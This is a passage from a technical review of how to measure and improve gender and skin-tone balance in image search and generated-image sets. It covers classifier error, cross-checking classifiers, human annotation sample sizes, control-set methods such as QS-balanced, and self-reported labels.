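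| Person shown | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total | Labelled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Woman | 18 | 5 | 23 | 79% |
| Man | 32 | 45 | 77 | 59% |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** | **100** | |

In the pool, the classifier was right for 70% of each gender. The quota then selected a larger share of the images labelled "woman" than of those labelled "man", which over-represented both correctly labelled women and mislabelled men. In the selected set, accuracy therefore rose to 79% for women and fell to 59% for men. Using these rates in the formula would give the correct 23%, but finding them requires human labels for the set, which could be used to calculate the true share directly.

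When the accuracies are unequal, the corrected estimate can be badly wrong. With the accuracies Doh and colleagues measured for DeepFace on the older Stable Diffusion faces, the correction would estimate 98% women for every set chosen with equal quotas. In the two pools considered earlier, the true figures were 54% and 83%.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check software that identifies patients with a disease from their records. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes how they can check extra records that the software marked as positive to find enough cases of a rare disease. The software's error rates in this sample don't represent its error rates for all patients, so the researchers have to correct for how they chose the records.

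Label precision is a better starting point for a selected set. If relevance is unrelated to gender and to classification errors, selection doesn't change either label's precision on average, so the composition formula gives the right estimate. If relevance is related to either, precision has to be measured on images near the top of the ranking, which again means labelling some of the selected images by hand.

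### Counting with a different classifier

A different classifier can give an independent count if its errors are unrelated to those of the classifier that chose the set. Its accuracies then stay the same within the set, so the correction works. For the set with 23% women, a checking classifier that was 95% accurate for both genders would count about 26% women, and the correction would bring this back to 23%.

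The check is less reliable when the two classifiers make some of the same errors. Suppose both are 95% accurate and the pool has 20% women, so that equal quotas produce a set with 42% women. If the checking classifier also mislabels half of the people the selecting classifier mislabeled, it will count about 46% women, and the correction will leave the estimate at 46%. The check would then miss about half of the shortfall from 50%. If the two classifiers made exactly the same errors, the count would be 50%.

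Different classifiers are often less accurate for the same groups of people. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) found that its own classifiers, like earlier commercial ones, made the most errors on darker-skinned women. In generated faces, shorter hair increased the errors for women but had a negligible effect for men. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports a similar pattern for IBM's Watson classifier, which correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but 75% of those with short hair. If two classifiers both treat short hair as a sign that someone is a man, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

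Two classifiers can also agree on many wrong labels even when their errors have no common cause. On the neutral faces that Doh and colleagues tested, InsightFace labelled only 39.5% of Black women as women, and DeepFace only 32.5%. If the errors were independent, both would still label about 41% of these women "man". FairFace made few errors on the same faces, so it would be a much better check on either of them.

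The choice of checking classifier therefore matters more than the number of classifiers. Classifiers can also agree because they are all accurate. Agreement alone can't show this, but a test against known labels can. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested FairFace this way.

Two tools built on the same model are a poor choice for this check because they could easily make the same mistakes. For example, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation can take its labels from a small classifier trained on CLIP embeddings or from CLIP prompts, but both methods use the same CLIP embedding of each image.

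### Two classifiers on LAION-5B

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) shows how much two classifiers can differ. The researchers audited LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. They sampled about a million image addresses and were able to download 464,161 images. After discarding very small faces, they labelled the remaining 79,902 faces with FairFace and DeepFace. They analysed the English and multilingual parts of the collection separately.

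FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, and DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. The choice of classifier affected the result far more than sampling error, which was at most about half a percentage point. Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White, the largest racial group, but FairFace labelled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did. DeepFace's labels suggested that Black women were under-represented, while FairFace's suggested that they were slightly over-represented.

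The disagreement about gender is consistent with DeepFace's tendency to label women as men. FairFace probably gives a more accurate count, but its published gender accuracy is 94%. If all the errors implied by that rate were women labelled as men, the true share of men would be about 51% to 55%, still a small majority.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues treat the agreement between the tools as evidence that the imbalances are real. But they acknowledge that both tools may share systematic biases, and that telling these apart from biases in the collection will require human labels or people's descriptions of themselves. The male majority is therefore better supported than its exact size, and the audit does not establish whether Black women are under-represented.

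### Asking people to label the images

The most direct check is to have human annotators label the images. They can label every image on a page of 50 or 100 search results, which removes sampling error. A selected set of training data may contain millions of images, so they have to label a random sample. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with a sample of 100 images and about 5 points with 400.

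If the set isn't much larger than the sample, the margin is smaller. For 100 images drawn from a set of 200, it is about 7 points.

Sampling separately from each inferred label can also reduce the margin of error. In the example with 95% accuracy, about 83% of the images labelled "woman" show women, compared with 1% of those labelled "man". Checking 200 images with each label would estimate the true share of women in a large set to within about 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for a simple random sample of 400. If the quota is not an even split, each label's result must be weighted by that label's share of the set.

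Even a small human check of classifier labels can be informative. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of text-to-image models, used DeepFace to label 8,100 images, and 76.4% of the gender labels were male. One of the researchers labelled a random sample of 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The paper acknowledges that the sample is small and that a single reviewer gives no measure of agreement between people, but argues that classifier errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

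Errors of that size are possible, however. With the accuracies that Doh and colleagues measured on the older Stable Diffusion faces, DeepFace would label about 74% of an evenly split collection male. The human check is better evidence, because a classifier with those accuracies would make about 12 errors in 50 images, and the reviewer found only two. Allowing for sampling error, the disagreement rate could be as high as 13%. Even if every disagreement were a woman labelled as a man, about 63% of the images would still show men.

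### What to count

Counting women and men separately from lighter and darker skin tones can miss a shortage of people who belong to two under-represented groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 36% of the faces from the image generator FLUX were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women. Four of the eight generators in the study produced no young Black women. These figures come from inferred labels, but human annotators could count the same combinations.

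The annotators should label both the balanced set and the set chosen by relevance alone, without knowing which images come from which set. Images that appear in both need only one label. An invented check of two sets of 100 images might give these results:

| Perceived group | Relevance alone | With a gender quota |
|---|---:|---:|
| Light-skinned women | 12 | 29 |
| Dark-skinned women | 3 | 4 |
| Light-skinned men | 58 | 40 |
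| Dark-skinned men | 9 | 8 |
| Person visible, but group unclear | 10 | 11 |
| No clear main person | 8 | 8 |

The quota raised the number of women from 15 to 33 but added only one dark-skinned woman. Reporting only the 33 could make the quota look like a failure because it didn't reach 50. Even with the count of 15 for comparison, the quota would appear to have helped all women if the results weren't broken down by skin tone.

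The unclear images need their own rows because how they are counted changes the result. In the balanced set, women make up 33% of all the images but 41% of those with a clear group. If the 11 unclear people were all women, the share of women in the whole set would be 44%. Teo and colleagues could safely discard unidentifiable images because there were so few of them. In the Occupations dataset, about 39% of the images have no gender label, so leaving them out could change the result considerably.

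Estimating a small subgroup's share accurately takes a large sample. If dark-skinned women make up 7% of a set, a sample of 400 images gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish the 6.8% and 8.3% in the earlier four-group example. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 1,100 images.

Sampling can also make balanced sets look unbalanced. If annotators check 25 images from each of many evenly split sets, the numbers of women and men will differ by an average of about 16% of the sample by chance. A metric that averages absolute differences, such as AbsBias, would count these differences as bias. Annotators can avoid this by labelling every image on a smaller number of pages.

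When pictures show several people, there is also a choice between counting people and counting images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* tested a method that made the racial mix of all generated people much more even, but reduced the variety within each picture by pushing everyone in it towards the same group. Similarly, search results can be balanced in total while some pages show mostly women and others mostly men.

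### When annotators disagree

How much annotators disagree depends on the attribute and the pictures. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of generated faces with and without expressions of pain, two annotators matched the intended gender every time but the intended race or ethnicity only 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. Clear generated portraits are easy to label, but on the Occupations images, agreement between annotators was only moderate.

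Some apparent classifier errors may come from this ambiguity. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes labels for the people in a large collection of web images. Two annotators checked 648 of the images, chosen to cover the inferred genders and races. On race and ethnicity, they disagreed with each other in much the same pattern as they disagreed with the classifier. A confusion matrix based on one person's labels would count every disagreement between that person and the classifier as a classifier error.

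Random mistakes by annotators make a skewed set look more even, just as classifier errors do. If one annotator labels 95% of each gender correctly, a set with 23% women will appear to have about 26%. Taking the majority of three independent annotators would reduce the error rate from 5% to about 0.7% and almost remove this effect. But an ambiguous picture may mislead all three, so a majority vote can't correct every mistake. Teo and colleagues also note that annotators bring their own biases and cultural background, and recommend recruiting people with diverse backgrounds.

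When annotators disagree about some images, the share of women can be reported as a range. If all the annotators see a woman in 40 of 100 images and a man in 48, and disagree about the other 12, the share of women is between 40% and 52%. A majority vote might turn this into 46%, which looks more precise than the labels justify. If the set chosen by relevance alone had a range of 15% to 25%, the quota would have increased the share of women however the disputed images were counted. If the two ranges overlapped, the result could depend on who labelled the disputed images.

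## Selecting with example images in place of labels

A quota on inferred labels works only as well as the classifier that infers them. Celis and Keswani tried to replace the classifier with a control set, a small collection of example images that varies in the way the selected set should. Their method selects images that fit the query and resemble the examples, without giving any image in the pool a gender or skin-tone label.

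### How the method uses the examples

A control set for gender contains equal numbers of women and men. The examples should be the same kind of picture as those in the pool, and should differ from one another in gender or skin tone but not in background or pose. Celis and Keswani used sets of 8 to 24 images.

Their main method, QS-balanced, gives every image in the pool a separate score for each example. For image I, example F and query q, the score is

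$$\mathrm{DS}_F(I) = (1-\alpha)\,A(q,I) + \alpha\,d(F,I).$$

Here A(q, I) is the image's distance from the query and d(F, I) is its distance from the example, so a lower score is better. The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests. The method measures the distance between two images using VGG-16, a neural network for recognising objects, which turns each image into a list of numbers.

The method takes the image with the lowest score for each example, skips duplicates, and repeats until the set is full. With 24 examples and 50 places, each example supplies about two images.

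Suppose a page has four places and the control set has one woman and one man. The table leaves out the step that puts both distances on a common scale.

| Image | Distance from query | Distance from example woman | Distance from example man | Score for woman | Score for man |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (man) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| B (man) | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
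| C (man) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D (woman) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| E (woman) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Relevance alone would select A, B, C and D, which show three men and one woman. QS-balanced selects D and E for the example woman and A and B for the example man. But if image C had the same background as the example woman's image, its distance from that image might be only 0.50. Its score would then be 0.35, and it would replace E.

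A slower version, MMR-balanced, adds one image at a time. Each new image should fit the query, resemble at least one example and differ from the images already chosen.

### Results on the two collections

The table shows results for sets of 50 images from the Occupations dataset. The distance from an even split is the root-mean-square measure used earlier for AUTOLABEL, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The "Examples alone" method ignores the query, and the last two rows show methods that reward variety of any kind.

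| Selection | Anti-stereotypical images | Distance from an even split | Dark-skinned people | Similarity to the query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's top 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Relevance alone | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| QS-balanced | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| MMR-balanced | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Examples alone | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| MMR | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
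| DET | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share well above that of Google's results or of sets chosen by relevance alone, but women made up only 35% of its sets on average, compared with 45% of Google's results. Because 52 of the 96 jobs employ mostly men and 44 mostly women, these figures are enough to estimate the average shares in each kind of job.

| Selection | Women, in jobs held mostly by men | Men, in jobs held mostly by women |
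|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 27% | 34% |
| QS-balanced | 32% | 61% |
| MMR-balanced | 36% | 55% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from adding men to the results for jobs such as nursing, where men became the majority. Women gained only about five percentage points in jobs held mostly by men. The sets were still more even than Google's, but an average of 0.45 makes them look closer to equal representation than they were.

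The gain also came with a loss of relevance. Selecting for relevance alone gave a similarity of 0.47, while a selection that ignored the job completely still had 0.30. QS-balanced lost about half of that difference, although Celis and Keswani describe the loss as small.

On CelebA, QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share from 0.08 to 0.23, while the share of images with the requested attribute fell from 93% to 88%. The composition formula gives about 0.31 for equal quotas with a 95% accurate classifier, so good labels could probably raise the anti-stereotypical share further. The examples helped most when the pool had suitable images of both genders. Women's share of the results for "receding hairline" rose from 12% to 38%, close to their 39% share of all images with that attribute. For "mustache" and "wearing lipstick", the examples made no difference.

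These figures come from the best of four control sets for each collection. For the Occupations images, Celis and Keswani picked two sets of 12 by hand from Google results and drew two sets of 24 at random from portraits of parliamentarians, with equal numbers of each gender and skin tone. All four sets made the results more gender-balanced than Google's. The set in the main table did best on skin tone, but one hand-picked set gave a slightly higher share of women. On CelebA, the four sets performed similarly.

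Choosing the best control set after seeing the results makes the main figures somewhat optimistic, and a search engine without labels couldn't make that choice. The Occupations control sets also worked poorly on CelebA. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) object in *Generalized People Diversity* that designing a control set by hand for each new collection is impractical for a web-scale system.

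### Whether the method avoids inference

QS-balanced avoids storing a label for each person, which may matter for privacy. But it can balance gender only if pictures of women tend to be closer to the example women than to the example men. The distance measure therefore acts as a classifier and can make similar errors.

The row for examples alone gives an idea of how large these errors are. Without the query, the method selects the same 50 images for every job. If a share w of them show women, the average anti-stereotypical share is

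$$\frac{52w + 44(1-w)}{96}.$$

The published average of 0.48 and standard deviation of 0.20 both fit a set with about 30% women. Women appeared in half of the examples and in about 43% of the pool's images with a gender label, so many of the images closest to an example woman must have shown men. This is possibly because the examples were formal portraits, which may resemble pictures of men in suits more than pictures of women in work clothes.

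Skin tone was even harder to balance. Half of the examples showed people with dark skin, but only 15% of the people selected by examples alone had dark skin, about the same share as in the pool. The distance measure's weak response to skin tone explains this low share better than a lack of suitable images, which is Celis and Keswani's explanation. Such a lack can limit the results for a particular job, but the pool had almost 1,000 images of dark-skinned people, more than enough for a selection that ignores the job. Adding more dark-skinned examples did increase their share of the results, so a control set weighted toward dark skin could offset part of the error, though finding the right mix would require labels.

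The same two researchers later measured this weakness directly. Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, use labelled examples to estimate the make-up of a collection instead of selecting from it. Let γ be the average similarity of two people from the same group minus that of two people from different groups. In its simplest form, their estimate of the difference between the shares of women and men is

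$$\hat d = \frac{\text{average similarity to example women} - \text{average similarity to example men}}{\gamma}.$$

On portraits of parliamentarians, γ was 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone. An error of 0.02 in the numerator would change the estimated gender gap by about 6 percentage points and the estimated skin-tone gap by about 25 points. In tests with 50 random examples, the gender estimates were accurate, while the skin-tone estimates were right on average but varied widely.

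Keswani and Celis reduced the problem by choosing better examples. They started with 200 labelled portraits and chose 50 that separated the groups well without repeating one another. This raised γ to 0.96 for gender and 0.34 for skin tone. The estimates varied less but became slightly biased, because the chosen examples were no longer typical of their groups. The researchers warn that such a set may contain only stereotypical-looking men and women and leave out transgender people, and they recommend that people review it.

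For a single collection, labelling 50 random images and counting them worked well and is simpler. The examples save money when auditing many similar collections, since the same 50 can be reused. But they are a poor check on QS-balanced, because both methods use VGG-16. A man whose picture resembles the example women could enter the set in a woman's place and then count towards the estimate for women.

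A large reference collection can also replace a small control set. Oesterling and colleagues designed their measure of representation to work directly on image embeddings, without group labels. Their experiments used labels to make the groups interpretable, so they don't show how well the label-free version would balance gender or skin tone. The researchers also warn that any bias in the reference collection carries over to the results.

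### Rewarding variety in general

A simpler option, which needs neither labels nor example images, is to select images that look different from one another and hope that the people in them differ too. Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR) repeatedly adds an image that fits the query but is unlike those already chosen. DET starts with roughly the 150 most relevant images and looks for the 50 for which the lists of numbers representing them are most spread out, as measured by a determinant.

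Images can differ in many ways, so a varied set may not be balanced by gender or skin tone. On the Occupations dataset, MMR didn't raise the anti-stereotypical share, and it reduced the share of dark-skinned people from 0.13 to 0.09. In Oesterling and colleagues' tests on UTKFace, it lowered men's share only from 67.8% to 64.6% and raised the White share from 38.4% to 45.0%.

Example images have a smaller advantage over general variety than the difference between the averages, 0.45 for QS-balanced and 0.39 for DET, would suggest. DET's results varied less from job to job, so the two methods were almost the same distance from an even split, and DET lost less relevance.

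Srinivasan and colleagues tried to select images that varied only in the people they showed. Their method, PATHS, reduces each image to 12 numbers, chosen with the help of phrases that combine a type of person with an attribute, such as "Buddhist". They removed information about backgrounds and adjusted the numbers using 30,000 sets of three images, in each of which annotators had picked the person who seemed most different. They then used MMR to select nine of 100 images for each search.

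Annotators from Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines compared each new page with one chosen by relevance alone. Each figure is the percentage of ratings in which they called the new page more diverse, minus the percentage in which they called it less diverse.

| Information used by MMR | Occupations dataset | Close-up pictures of varied people |
|---|---:|---:|
| All visual features | −30.6 | +55.6 |
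| Gender and skin-tone classifiers | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

Selecting for general variety worked well when nearly every picture was a close-up of a person, but it made the Occupations pages less diverse, probably by favouring drawings and unusual scenes. PATHS did well on both collections. It also selected images that differed in ways a gender and skin-tone quota does not cover, such as one of a bride in a wheelchair.

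The ratings don't measure how many women or dark-skinned people appeared on the pages, so they can't establish that PATHS would meet a quota. How PATHS measures difference also depends on its annotators, who came from a pool of only eight people. In a test of 100 sets of three images, they picked the person with a different gender expression 81 times and the person with a different skin tone 11 times. A method trained on such judgements may increase gender diversity more than skin-tone diversity.

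Changing the search query takes even less work. *FairRAG* (2024), a system that finds reference photographs for an image generator, adds the words "with any age, gender, skin tone" to each search. It then uses predicted labels to balance the photographs, so the extra words don't replace the labels.

### Human labels for a shortlist

Human annotators can fill a quota without labelling the whole pool. They can start with the most relevant image and work down the ranking until they have found, for example, 25 women and 25 men. If the labels are the same, this produces the same set as labelling the whole pool, because no lower-ranked image would have been chosen.

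The amount of annotation needed depends on how rare the missing group is. If women appear in 10% of the relevant images, finding 25 images of women means checking an average of 250 images, or 750 judgements with three annotators per image. At 2%, it means checking 1,250 images. This is practical for a few hundred popular searches but not for every search on the web. The rankings also change as new images arrive.

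A classifier can reduce the work if people check its suggestions. In the earlier pool with 20% women and a 95% accurate classifier, about 83% of the images labelled "woman" show women, so annotators would have to check only about 30 of them to find 25 women. When men had the higher relevance scores, they would have to check about 46. Rejecting a man wrongly labelled "woman" takes a little time but keeps him from taking a place in the set. Women whom the classifier labels "man" could still be missed.

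Ghosh and colleagues note that relying on crowd workers for demographic labels is also problematic. About 620 people labelled the Occupations images, and many images still had no agreed gender. Annotators also infer gender from appearance, so using human labels removes the classifier's errors but not the objection to sorting people without their consent.

### Labels from the people shown

The most direct way to address that objection is to ask the people in the pictures. They can describe their own gender, including as non-binary, or decline to answer. A photo agency could ask its models when they sign a release form, and a professional directory could add an optional question to its profiles.

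This is not possible for most web images, because the search engine has no contact with the person shown. Ghosh and colleagues point out that legal and social barriers may prevent organisations from collecting demographic data even about people they deal with directly, such as job applicants or borrowers.

Missing answers can also skew the result. Suppose a directory has 100 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned women who are equally relevant, but only 40 of the dark-skinned women and 80 of the light-skinned women state their gender. If only people with a stated gender can fill the women's places, dark-skinned women will receive a third of those places on average instead of half, even though every label is correct and the gender quota is met exactly.

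Self-reported labels may also differ from what viewers see, so they suit a professional directory better than a page of search results.
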